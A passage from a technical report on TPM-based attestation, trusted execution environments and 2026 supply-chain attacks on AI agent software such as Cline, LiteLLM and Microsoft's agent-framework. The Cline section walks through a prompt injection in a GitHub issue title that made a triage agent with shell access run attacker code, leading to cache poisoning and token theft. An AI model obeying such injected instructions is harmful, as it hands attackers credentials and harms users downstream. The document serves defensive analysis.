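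Real machines spread the measurements over several registers so that a new kernel, for example, does not alter the value for the firmware. The later stages of start-up also have to record measurements. According to its documentation, systemd, the software that starts most Linux systems, records the kernel, the options passed to it, the small temporary file system used during start-up and, later, details of the disks. The firmware should also record certain information about the hardware, but the systemd project found that many machines don't do so, and systemd now records it as well.

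### How a quote works

Malware on a server could falsely report that the registers hold the right values, so the TPM signs the values with a key that never leaves the chip. The signed report is called a quote.

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in remote attestation. When a coding agent needs access to a customer database, the server it runs on is the attester, which has to prove its state, and the database is the relying party, which has to decide whether to let the agent in. The verifier, perhaps a machine run by the company's security team, examines the server's evidence. It relies on an endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, to vouch for the TPM's key, and on a reference value provider to supply the hashes the approved software should have.

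The exchange goes as follows:

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, known as a nonce, and sends it to the server with a list of the registers it wants to see.
2. The server's TPM signs the register values together with the nonce.
3. The server returns this quote along with a log that names each component it loaded and gives its hash.
4. The verifier checks the evidence and reports the result, and the database grants or refuses access.

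The log is necessary because a final value such as R3 does not reveal what went into it. The verifier puts the logged hashes through the register formula and compares the result with the signed value. The log can therefore sit in an ordinary file, since any change to it would produce a different result. Fedorkow and colleagues list the checks, each of which catches a different problem:

| Check | What a failure suggests |
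|---|---|
| Is the TPM's signature correct? | Someone has altered or invented the quote |
| Does the quote contain the verifier's nonce? | The server has sent an old quote |
| Does the log reproduce the signed registers? | Someone has edited the log |
| Do the logged hashes match the reference values? | The server has loaded something unapproved |
| Did the answer arrive soon enough? | The evidence may be out of date |

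Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested the main checks on a software-emulated TPM that reserved one register for the agent's model. A good, fresh quote passed. When Sokolov recorded a different value for the model, the signature was still correct but the register no longer matched. An old quote failed the nonce check. A quote can also carry the hash of a record of what the agent did. The test shows that the procedure works, but it did not test the strength of real chips, and it used a made-up hash in place of a real model's.

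A TPM has to sign quotes with a separate attestation key, which it restricts to that use. If it signed them with a general-purpose key, malware could write a false report and have the TPM sign it like any other data.

A compromised server could also forward the verifier's nonce to a healthy server and present that server's quote as its own. The verifier can detect this by checking whether the attestation key's certificate carries the same serial number as the certificate that identified the server when it connected.

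The result of the check can reach the database in two ways. In the background-check model (Birkholz et al.), the database passes the quote to the verifier and waits for an answer. In the passport model, the server gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to any number of services. A passport saves work, but it describes the server as it was when the verifier issued it, so each service needs a limit on how old a passport it will accept.

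Passing attestation should not be enough to gain access. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that allows only laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. Likewise, the database must still check whose agent is making the request and what that agent may read.

### Sealing a secret to a measured state

A TPM can use the values in its registers to control access to secrets without any verifier. An operator can seal a secret by having the TPM encrypt it so that the TPM will decrypt it only while chosen registers hold specified values.

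Suppose an agent keeps its tokens on a server's encrypted disk, and the operator seals the disk key to the TPM register values for the approved firmware, loader and kernel. A thief who moves the disk to another computer cannot read it, because only the original TPM can unseal the key. If the thief instead starts the original server from a USB stick with a different kernel, the register values no longer match and the TPM does not unseal the key.

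Sealing protects a secret only until the TPM releases it. Once the approved system has started and unlocked the disk, malware running on it can read the tokens if it has the necessary permissions. For secrets needed only during start-up, systemd partly reduces this risk. It extends a TPM register with a short text marker at each phase of start-up, so a secret sealed to an early phase becomes unavailable when the next phase begins. An operator can avoid releasing a signing key at all by keeping it in the TPM and allowing its use only in the approved state.

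Every kernel update changes the registers. An operator who forgets to reseal the secret before restarting will be locked out. To avoid this, the operator can seal the secret to a public key, so that the TPM accepts any register values that the holder of the private key has signed. The operator must then protect the private key too, because a thief who obtains it can approve a malicious kernel.

A remote service can apply the same idea with a quote. In one use that Birkholz and colleagues describe, a manufacturer ships devices with an encrypted machine-learning model and sends the decryption key only to devices that pass attestation. This protects the model from attackers, who may include the customer.

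### Checking software after start-up

An agent's framework, tools and skills load long after the kernel, so boot measurements do not cover them. Linux can continue measuring files after boot with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) describes how the kernel hashes files according to a policy, adds the hashes to a log and extends a TPM register with them. A verifier can then ask for a quote at any time and see which measured files the machine has used since it started.

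Keylime, an open-source system, automates these requests. According to *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (2024), it began at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and the software company Red Hat now supports it. A small program on each machine collects the quotes and logs, a registrar tracks the machines, and a verifier compares the logged hashes with a list the administrator has approved.

In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), researchers ran a script that was not on the approved list, and Keylime detected it in under a second. They also compiled the Linux kernel, which requires reading and running many files, with a policy that measured every program and every file read by the administrator account. They saw no noticeable slowdown.

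A second is still long enough for malware to send a stolen token to the attacker. Keylime can then trigger a response, such as cutting the server off, but someone also has to cancel the token. An extension called IMA-Appraisal can act sooner because it runs on the machine itself, where it compares each file with an expected value and can block a file that does not match.

Both approaches need an up-to-date list of approved files, which is hard to maintain. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments with Keylime and IMA in which unexpected operating-system updates set off false alarms. An administrator who sees many such alarms may start approving new hashes without checking them, which makes the list useless. The same experiments identified five ways for an attacker to evade detection. Policies that adjust to updates automatically reduced these problems, but they depend on a secure source of updates.

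The policy also has to cover scripts and instruction files. Much of an agent's software consists of Python scripts, which the Python interpreter reads as data. A policy that measures only the programs a machine executes will record the interpreter but miss the scripts. Instruction files matter because a text file such as SKILL.md can redirect an agent without adding any code. *PDRIMA* (2025) mentions a system designed to measure text files that IMA does not cover. It also points out that IMA and its extensions all depend on an uncompromised kernel. An attacker who takes over the kernel cannot erase what the TPM has already recorded, but can stop the TPM from recording anything new.

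### Trusted execution environments

A company that rents a server has to trust the cloud provider as well as its own software. The provider's hypervisor, the program that runs many customers' virtual machines on one computer, can ordinarily read those machines' memory, including any tokens an agent is using. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this.

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory so that the hypervisor cannot read it, and hashes the machine's initial contents before it starts. On request, the processor produces a signed report that contains this hash, with certificates that lead back to AMD or Intel. The customer can check the report before sending the agent its keys.

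The initial hash covers what was in memory at launch, which may be little more than firmware. Intel's design adds registers that software can extend later, much like those of a TPM. For AMD's processors, *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes a virtual TPM that runs inside the protected machine, out of the hypervisor's reach. Keylime normally accepts a TPM only if a manufacturer on its list has certified it, and a virtual one has no manufacturer. The researchers therefore used the processor's signed report to authenticate the virtual TPM when the machine registered. The rest of Keylime's procedure worked unchanged.

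Large models usually run on graphics processors, which are outside the main processor's protection. Nvidia added a protected mode to its data-centre graphics processors, starting with the H100. The graphics processor signs a report on its firmware and settings, and the virtual machine checks that report before sending any data to the graphics processor over an encrypted connection. Neither report identifies the model unless the operator has the model's files measured, and Sokolov notes that not all deployments do this.

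Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, shows how ordinary users can benefit from attestation. Apple publishes its servers' software images and records their measurements in a transparency log. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements appear in the log can read it. Apple would have to list any special version that copies one person's requests in public, where outside researchers could ask for an explanation. This makes secret changes risky, but somebody still has to examine the listed software. Apple also makes the chips, the servers' software and the user's device, so users who distrust Apple altogether gain less.

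### Where the approved hashes come from

A verifier checks whether a machine runs approved software, so malicious software will pass if it has been approved. In November 2026, malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package contained a credential stealer. If a company's verifier had automatically approved the hash of every new file on PyPI, servers running the stealer would have passed every check. A company that approved each version by hand could have spotted the new files at once, provided that IMA was measuring them.

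Fedorkow and colleagues expect the manufacturer to supply the reference values in a signed file, but also allow them to come from a third party or be copied from a machine that the owner believes to be in good condition. Copying is convenient but risky, because any malware already on that machine becomes part of the approved state. For open-source software, the verifier can work out the values independently. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation* notes that a script only needs to be hashed, while a compiled program needs a reproducible build.

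Verifiers usually trust reference values because of the signature on them. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can alter the values, or the rules for applying them, compromises the whole process. An attacker who steals the key that signs them can approve a malicious release for every machine whose verifier trusts that key, so attestation shares the weaknesses of software signing. A March 2026 draft standard in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* defines a common format for reference values, which should make them easier to exchange, but the verifier will still have to decide whose values to accept.

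Attestation also does not catch malicious code that an intruder adds during the build, because the publisher will unknowingly sign the hashes of the altered software. Fedorkow and colleagues consider insider attacks on source code and build systems particularly hard to detect.

### What a quote misses

The nonce proves that the TPM signed the quote recently, but the measurements in it may be much older. On a server that has been running for 90 days, the boot measurements are 90 days old. If an attacker has since exploited a bug to change the kernel in memory, the registers still describe the kernel as it was when it loaded. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous memory checking out of their design, as a problem that researchers are still working on.

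IMA narrows this gap for files but not for memory. If an attacker takes over a running program without loading a new file, IMA has nothing to measure. An agent can be subverted even more simply, by following instructions in a malicious bug report. Its framework, tools and model all keep their approved hashes, so the quote stays accurate even if the agent is sending the company's source code to a stranger.

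### Trust in the chip maker

A verifier accepts a quote because the manufacturer has certified the key that signed it. Sokolov concludes that attestation still requires trust, but moves it to the hardware vendor and the verifier. According to Birkholz and colleagues, some manufacturers generate attestation keys outside the device and copy them in. Anyone who copies those keys at the factory can forge quotes from the devices that receive them. A chip that generates its own key avoids this danger, but the manufacturer must still ensure that it certifies only keys from genuine chips.

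Attestation also depends on the owner protecting the hardware. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that a verifier may not notice if a thief moves a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device. Researchers have also extracted secrets from both TPMs and TEEs in the laboratory. A company can limit the damage by having its verifier accept only the keys of machines it owns, instead of those of every chip from the same manufacturer. An attacker who buys an identical chip and extracts its key then cannot use that key to impersonate one of the company's servers, and has to gain access to a chip the company already uses.

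## Malicious releases published around the official build

In 2026, attackers bypassed the official build and uploaded malicious releases of three widely used pieces of agent software to a registry: the Cline coding agent in February, LiteLLM in March and Microsoft's agent-framework package in November.

### Cline 2.3.0

Cline is an open-source coding agent, and developers can install its command-line version from npm. On February 17, 2026, someone published version 2.3.0 with a stolen npm token. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the exposure of that token to an AI agent that the project used to sort its own bug reports. From December 21, 2025, a workflow passed every new GitHub issue to Anthropic's model Claude, which could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue and so reach the publishing tokens in four steps:

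1. The attacker opens an issue with instructions in its title. The model follows them and runs the attacker's code.
2. This code cannot change the repository, but it can write to a cache that the nightly release workflow also uses. It fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, so GitHub deletes the genuine entries.
3. The code adds malicious entries under the names that the nightly workflow expects.
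4. The nightly workflow loads them, and the attacker's code now runs where it can read the tokens.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the problem privately on January 1, 2026. Cline did not act until Khan published the details on February 9. It then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. The staff checked npm's management page, saw no active tokens, and thought they had finished. Eight days later, the attacker used the token they had missed.

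The attacker added a single script that ran at installation and installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent. The Cline program itself was identical to the previous version. The release stayed up for about eight hours, until the maintainers published 2.4.0 and revoked the token. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. That fits the package's usual traffic of roughly 4,600 downloads in eight hours, based on the 418,545 downloads in the preceding 30 days reported in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026). According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft's security team saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

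Likhith considers OpenClaw a dangerous payload because it can run commands, read credentials and keep a service running in the background. Plate rates the impact as low because the script didn't install or start that service. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. The harm was small because of the payload the attacker chose. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but npm kept offering it for most of the day.

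### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy, Aqua Security's free scanner, searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it inside their release pipelines, where it may be able to read the same secrets as every other step. On March 19, 2026, a group called TeamPCP used one of Aqua's service accounts to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* explains that the group's commit changed only the pipeline's instructions. During the build, a fake copy of a standard GitHub step added a backdoor to the source files. Aqua's own pipeline therefore produced malware, while Homebrew, a package manager that compiles Trivy from the repository, produced a clean program. TeamPCP also moved 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's ready-made GitHub step to malicious code.

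LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its pipeline. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, name three mistakes that made this dangerous: installing whatever version of Trivy was newest, running all pipeline steps in one shared environment, and keeping long-lived publishing credentials there. Boost Security counted more than 230 secrets within reach of the scanning job, including the ones for PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff believe a malicious copy of Trivy read them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the exposure of the PyPI token to Trivy.

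Nobody has shown which copy of Trivy was responsible. Boost Security examined a sample of the pipeline's logs from March 19 to 24 and found that every run had installed the clean version, 0.69.3. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* (2026) blames Trivy's GitHub step, but Boost Security found no use of it in LiteLLM's workflows. A developer or another job may have downloaded the malicious program directly. The evidence that TeamPCP carried out both attacks is stronger. The group left similar taunts in both attacks, and Boost Security sampled 95 accounts that had posted spam about Trivy and found that 89 had also posted spam about LiteLLM.

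The attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI on March 24 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 soon after. In the first version, the malware ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. The second added a start-up file, so the malware ran whenever Python started. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a website whose name resembled LiteLLM's own. People who ran the official container image were safe because its dependencies were pinned to specific versions.

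The attacker also controlled the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive. At 12:49 UTC, the attacker used it to close the public issue in which a researcher had warned users, then made 70 of the company's private repositories public in just over three minutes. One of them contained a private key for creating software licences. Datadog Security Labs reports that in the same week the campaign reached Telnyx, a telephone-services company, whose PyPI package carried malware on March 27.

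Download estimates for the malicious LiteLLM releases range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* reports 46,996 downloads before PyPI isolated the releases at 11:25 UTC. Red Sky Alliance says the releases were available for about three hours and that the package normally gets 3.4 million downloads a day, which would be about 425,000 downloads in three hours.

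The length of the window explains much of the difference. LiteLLM's own estimate is about 40 minutes, close to BestHub's. The daily figure also covers every version of the package. At that rate, there would be about 109,000 downloads in 46 minutes, more than twice BestHub's count, but many of them would have been of older, clean versions. Neither figure is a count of victims, because an automated pipeline can download the same package many times a day, while a company proxy can download it once and pass it to hundreds of machines.

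### Microsoft's agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2

Less is known about how the attacker published the two agent-framework releases on November 17, 2026. Read and colleagues, at the security company Wiz, found signs that the releases had bypassed Microsoft's normal process. The repository had no tag for version 1.26.1, and the malicious code was not in its main branch. Microsoft usually published a wheel (a ready-to-install package) with a source archive and a matching version of the framework's core package. Version 1.26.1 came only as a wheel and still depended on version 1.26.0 of the core. The researchers suspected that someone had built it elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI, but they had not confirmed the cause.

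Microsoft later supported part of that account. On November 25, Taylor wrote in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (2026) that someone had uploaded both versions without authorization and that the malicious code was in the packages, not the repository. Taylor did not explain how the uploader got access. Microsoft had taken the repository offline and would restore it only when confident that doing so was safe. On December 1, Le Monde Informatique reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework : deux versions piégées sur PyPI* (2026) that Microsoft had still not announced a date for restoring it.

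SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) identifies a maintainer, "vibiret", who had joined PyPI on the day of the attack and could publish to agent-framework and five related packages. The account still had access to all six packages a day later. PyPI does not show who uploaded a file, and neither PyPI nor Microsoft had released the log that would identify the uploader. If vibiret was the attacker's account, the attacker probably had more than a stolen upload token, because such a token cannot add a maintainer.

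The attacker uploaded a second malicious version 33 minutes after the first, which had already been removed. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) puts the total time online at about 45 minutes, while Wiz gives an upper limit of 55.

The stolen data went to a free web service that kept at most 100 messages. Read and colleagues confirmed that the service captured no more than 50 messages. There could be fewer victims than messages, because one machine could send a new message each time Python started. But a single message could contain working credentials for a company's cloud account and release pipeline.

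The second version also tried to obtain new credentials. Inside a GitHub pipeline that had permission to request identity tokens, it requested tokens that an attacker could exchange for access to Azure. An attacker could therefore have gained access to a company's cloud account even if the company had removed every stored password from its pipeline. KBY Technologies reports that one security firm found the equivalent request for Azure DevOps malformed, so it would have failed, and that another had not confirmed that the malware obtained any new token.

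### Whether a provenance rule would have worked

Suppose that users' installers had refused any release without a provenance record from the project's official pipeline. None of these malicious releases came from that pipeline, so the rule would have blocked them all. It would have been practical only if the legitimate releases had such records:

| Package | Did legitimate releases have provenance records? | Effect of the rule |
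|---|---|---|
| Cline | At least one nightly build did; accounts of earlier stable releases conflict | Blocks 2.3.0, and may have been usable beforehand |
| LiteLLM | Apparently not | Blocks the malware and every legitimate release |
| agent-framework | Not the last clean version, 1.26.0 | Blocks the malware and 1.26.0 |

Likhith says that all of Cline's earlier legitimate releases used trusted publishing and had provenance records. But Cline wrote that versions from 2.4.0 onwards "now include" provenance records, which suggests that earlier stable versions did not. Plate compares 2.3.0 with a nightly build that did have a record. The number in that build's name appears to be a timestamp for 12:17 UTC on February 17, about 50 minutes after the malicious upload. If so, Cline had set up trusted publishing by that day, but the build is not evidence that users could have relied on records for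 stable releases before the attack.

If Cline had disabled token uploads, npm would have refused version 2.3.0, which would have protected even users who checked nothing. Plate concludes from the registry's data that the project had left these uploads enabled alongside trusted publishing, although npm recommends restricting them. Checking npm's own signature would not have exposed the malicious release, because the registry had signed it with the same key as the legitimate nightly build.

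Even a strict rule would have left Cline exposed before February 9, because an attacker could have used the cache to tamper with a nightly build inside the official pipeline, and any provenance record for that build would have been genuine. The same limit applies to Trivy 0.69.4, since Aqua's pipeline built it.

LiteLLM published releases with stored credentials. Its plan to move to trusted publishing came only after the attack, according to Dholakia and Jaff. The plan also separates security scans from publishing so that a malicious scanner could not reach even a short-lived token.

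SafeDep notes that the missing record did not distinguish the malicious versions of agent-framework from the clean one. Microsoft had a similar attack six months earlier, in May 2026, when someone uploaded three malicious versions of its durabletask package directly to PyPI within 35 minutes. StepSecurity found no matching tags or pipeline runs. SafeDep attributes that attack to a stolen token and found no evidence linking it to the November attack.

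Even without provenance records, a user's software could have checked for a matching tag in the source repository. This would have stopped the LiteLLM and agent-framework releases, which had no matching tags. The check is weaker than verifying provenance because anyone who can write to the repository can add a tag. TeamPCP controlled an account that could write to LiteLLM's repositories within about two hours of the first upload, and perhaps earlier. Requiring a source archive would be weaker still, since the attacker could upload one.

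### Measured boot on the victims' machines

Measured boot would not have detected any of these releases. Python and npm packages load after the stages it records, so a server running the stealer would still have produced a correct attestation quote.

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture could have recorded the new files, but only if its policy covered text files, such as the start-up file in LiteLLM 1.82.8 and both agent-framework releases. Its appraisal extension could have blocked the start-up file before Python read it.

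Keeping a list of approved files would be realistic on a production server whose software rarely changes. It is harder on automated build systems, which install new packages all day, and KBY Technologies cites a finding that the agent-framework stealer was written mainly for those systems.

Hardware could have better protected the publishers' credentials if the registries had accepted a key held in a hardware keystore instead of a bearer token. An attacker who relied on Cline's vulnerable workflow would have lost the use of such a key when Cline removed the workflow on February 9, eight days before the malicious upload.

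### Attacks missing from the record

Case reports leave out attacks that defences stopped. If an installer rejects a release for lacking a provenance record, the user sees a failed installation and may never learn that the file was malicious. These incidents therefore show how attackers got past weak defences, but not how often stronger ones work.

Reports also leave out attacks that nobody found. An engineer found the LiteLLM malware while investigating a crash caused by a programming error in it. According to BestHub, a plug-in for the code editor Cursor automatically downloaded LiteLLM on the engineer's computer at 10:58 UTC. The malicious start-up file launched another Python process, which ran the same file and launched another, until about 11,000 processes had used up the computer's memory.

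Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that nobody would have noticed the attack without this error. That may go too far, because Khan was watching the Telegram channel where, that morning, TeamPCP had announced a large attack. A quieter group with better code might have kept collecting credentials for much longer.

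## Malicious releases with valid signatures, and stolen signing keys

A rule that accepts only releases from a project's official pipeline would have blocked the malicious versions of Cline, LiteLLM and Microsoft's agent-framework. It does not block malware that the official pipeline builds and signs. LiteLLM's pipeline built and signed malware on October 21, 2026, seven months after attackers uploaded malicious LiteLLM releases with a stolen PyPI token.

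### How LiteLLM's pipeline came to sign malware

LiteLLM had tightened its release process after March. The changes Dholakia lists are trusted publishing to PyPI, container images signed with Cosign, Docker release tags that nobody can change after publication, and a separate repository for releases. Dholakia and Jaff wanted users to stay safe even if someone published with stolen registry credentials, but the October attacker didn't need those credentials.

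The attack began with a tool for AI agents. LiteLLM Agent Platform was an experimental system whose agents wrote code and proposed changes on GitHub. On May 27, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to its own copy of the platform, in a configuration file in a public repository. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and noted which keys they had to revoke, but they never revoked the master key. It still worked 136 days later. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, an account written with LiteLLM's director of security, describes what the attacker did with it:

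1. On October 10, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied the GitHub token that its agents used. The agents only had to propose changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gave full control of every repository.
2. The attacker added workflows to LiteLLM's repositories that sent out the secrets its pipelines could read. These included the GitHub tokens of two engineers.
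3. The attacker proposed a change that would make the release pipeline fetch its code from a different repository. The proposal failed to win approval, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the repository's protections and made the change directly.
4. With one engineer's token the attacker started a release, and with the other's approved it. The pipeline did the rest.

GitHub normally asks an owner to authenticate again before a sensitive change. It didn't here because the stolen token came from GitHub's command-line tool, and GitHub treats such tokens as having already passed two-factor authentication.

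The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) identifies the substitute repository as "Berri-AI/litellm", which differs from the real "BerriAI/litellm" only by a hyphen. It also reports that the attacker deleted the records of the October 10 workflows within minutes, and those of the release runs about 15 minutes after the upload. Zanki's *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the security company Socket still found traces of the October 10 workflows, which supports LiteLLM's dates. In its first explanation, published on the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrongly suspected that the token had leaked through the logs of an internal server.

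### What the release did

PyPI offered version 1.107.0 from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The container images stayed on Docker Hub until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. In March, pinned dependencies had protected users of the official image. This time the images themselves were malicious, including the one labelled "latest", which many users download by default. Unchangeable release tags did not prevent this because the attacker published a new version rather than altering an old one.

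The release added two Python start-up files, one more than version 1.82.8 had added in March. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that one launched a credential stealer. The other started a background program that every hour looked up a server address in a file on GitHub, ran the stealer again, and downloaded and ran whatever code that server offered. Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, points out that using pip to install a clean version over the bad one would have run the malware again, because pip is itself a Python program.

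The stealer took SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and logins for AI tools such as Claude, Codex and Cursor. If it found a LiteLLM proxy's database, it also took the keys for model providers stored there. A company that routes all its agents through one proxy could have its keys for every provider stolen at once.

The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). As in March, that is not a count of victims. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the victim's expense. By October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

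### Two approvals, one intruder

LiteLLM normally required an engineer to start each release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, to approve it. Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that it could publish fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to release a new version together.

Requiring two people reduces the risk only to the extent that thefts of their credentials are independent, as the calculation for k-of-n signatures showed. Here the thefts were not independent, because LiteLLM's pipelines could read tokens belonging to both engineers, and the attacker's workflows collected them within about a minute.

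The office device would have stopped an attacker who held only the engineers' tokens. Wang concedes that someone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the requirement, and the attacker did override other protections that way. The temporary rule made the attack harder to notice, but the attack may have been possible without it.

GitHub enforced the approval, so whoever controlled the GitHub organization could switch it off. LiteLLM could instead keep a second signing key in the office device and have users' software require a signature from it, as The Update Framework allows. An attacker with every GitHub token could still publish a release, but users' software would reject it. The person at the device would still have to inspect each release, and ordinary installers don't check for a second signature.

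The attacker changed LiteLLM's pipeline between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, at least half an hour before the release appeared, so the maintainers had a little time to notice. But it was between about 3 and 4 a.m. Pacific time, so an alert would have had to wake someone.

### Which checks could have caught it

A user who checked the image's signature against LiteLLM's public key would have got a valid result. Nor could trusted publishing help, since the upload came from the pipeline that LiteLLM had authorized. Other checks would have done better:

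| Check before installation | Result for 1.107.0 |
|---|---|
| Is the image signed with the project's key? | Accepts it |
| Did the registered pipeline upload the package? | Accepts it |
| Does the repository have a v1.107.0 tag? | Accepts it, if the tag existed by then |
| Does a provenance record name the release repository? | Would accept it |
| Does a provenance record name BerriAI/litellm as the origin of the code? | Would reject it, if the record listed code fetched during the build |
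| Do the package's files match the official source? | Rejects it |
| Does a rebuild from the official source give the same files? | Rejects it |

A policy that checks the source repository can catch a lookalike repository only if the provenance record identifies where the code came from. For a GitHub pipeline, the record normally names the repository that holds the workflow. LiteLLM had moved its release workflow into a separate repository, and the workflow fetched the code from elsewhere, so a record would have correctly named the workflow's repository as the source. SLSA's format has a place to list such extra inputs, but even Level 3 does not require the list to be complete. Separating the release repository made the credentials harder to reach, but it also made the usual provenance check less informative.

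If the record did list the fetched code, a program comparing names exactly would reject "Berri-AI" because of the hyphen, which a tired reviewer might miss. Users could also approve one commit of the release workflow and refuse anything built with any other. That would have caught the attacker's edit, but users would have to review the workflow again each time LiteLLM legitimately changed it.

Comparing the package with the source is more direct. Singh did this and found that the release did not match its own tag, because the commit tagged v1.107.0 had the version number 1.108.0. The source archive on PyPI matched a later official commit, apart from five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in the clean version 1.106.2. The fifth file contained the attacker's only visible change, a line configuring the build tool to include a folder called "cook", which was missing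 from the archive.

A check that required an exact match would have rejected LiteLLM's clean releases as well, and users would probably have switched it off. A check that allowed the four routine edits would have left one suspicious line to examine. The ready-to-install packages were easier to judge because they contained three Python start-up and malware files that were not in the official repository.

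An easier test, which needs neither signatures nor source code, is to hold back any update that adds a file Python runs at start-up. It would have flagged this release, as well as LiteLLM 1.82.8 in March and both malicious versions of agent-framework in November. Some legitimate packages use such files, so somebody would have to review the exceptions, and an attacker who knew about the test could put the malware in the package's ordinary code instead.

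### Whether keyless signing fixes this

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on October 23. From version 1.111.0-dev.3, which it announced on November 15, LiteLLM signs releases with keyless Cosign and no longer stores a key.

Keyless signing would not have stopped the October release. The hijacked pipeline would have obtained a valid certificate in its own name, because changing what a workflow does does not change its name.

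Keyless signing does help after an attack, because an intruder who is locked out of the pipeline can no longer sign in the pipeline's name. In the LiteLLM attack, the intruder ran workflows designed to take every secret in LiteLLM's pipelines, and LiteLLM assumed that all its keys had been stolen. Anyone who copied the old image-signing key could go on signing images long after losing access to GitHub. Some users would accept those images, because the safer of the two addresses LiteLLM had given for its public key was fixed to an old commit and still leads to the old key.

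A keyless certificate also records which commit of the workflow made the signature, and the transparency log keeps that record. The attacker could delete the run records on GitHub but not the log entry, so investigators could still have traced the signature to the altered workflow. A user with a strict enough policy could also have rejected the signature.

The drawback of keyless signing is that LiteLLM can no longer withdraw a bad signature by replacing a key. A keyless signature made on the day of an attack stays valid because the pipeline made it while the certificate was current, so users have to block the release by its hash or version number. Replacing a stored key invalidates the malicious image's signature for anyone who adopts the new key, but it also invalidates the signature on every good image signed with the old key.

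### Mini Shai-Hulud

The LiteLLM attacker needed an owner's token to take over a pipeline, but an earlier campaign showed that an outsider could get malware past provenance checks with much less access. On May 11, 2026, the security company Aikido discovered malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, in a campaign now called Mini Shai-Hulud. One was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python library for Mistral's models. LiteLLM wasn't affected that time because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't install the library.

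Some of the malicious npm packages had valid provenance records. One victim was TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. According to its maintainers' post-mortem, the attacker proposed a change from a copy of TanStack's repository, and an automatic workflow ran the proposed code. That code planted malicious files in a cache that the release pipeline also used. When the pipeline next ran, the planted code read the pipeline's short-lived identity token from memory and used it to publish to npm. The attacker never stole an npm password or a stored publishing token.

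Adnan Khan had warned Cline about this route in January. The provenance records correctly named TanStack's repository and release workflow, so even a source-repository policy strict enough to catch LiteLLM's lookalike would have accepted the packages. Only comparing the packages with the source, or rebuilding them independently without the poisoned cache, would have revealed the added code.

SLSA Level 3 prohibits one build from planting files in another build's cache. Even on a platform that meets this requirement for builds that use it properly, a project loses the protection if it shares a cache between trusted and untrusted workflows. A user who sees a valid record cannot easily tell whether the project shares its cache this way.

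### Copying a key and borrowing its use

In both attacks, the attackers gained use of a pipeline's key or identity, so the malicious release did not depend on a copied signing key. A hardware keystore does not prevent this. An attacker with such access must act through a system that the owner can monitor and shut down, whereas a copied key works until every verifier stops trusting it.

OpenAI narrowly avoided the more serious kind of theft. On March 31, 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. OpenAI said in April that one of them had run inside the pipeline that signs its Mac applications, including ChatGPT and Codex. The pipeline had access to OpenAI's signing certificate and the matching private key. With a copy of that key, the attacker could have signed a fake ChatGPT application that a Mac would attribute to OpenAI.

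OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the key, based on when the malware ran and when the pipeline loaded the certificate, but it still acted as if the key had been stolen. It signed new versions with a new certificate and gave users until May 8 to update before it revoked the old certificate. It also worked with Apple to block approval of new software signed with the old certificate. Apple's approval, which involves an automatic malware scan, is a useful second barrier because a thief could not obtain it with the key alone.

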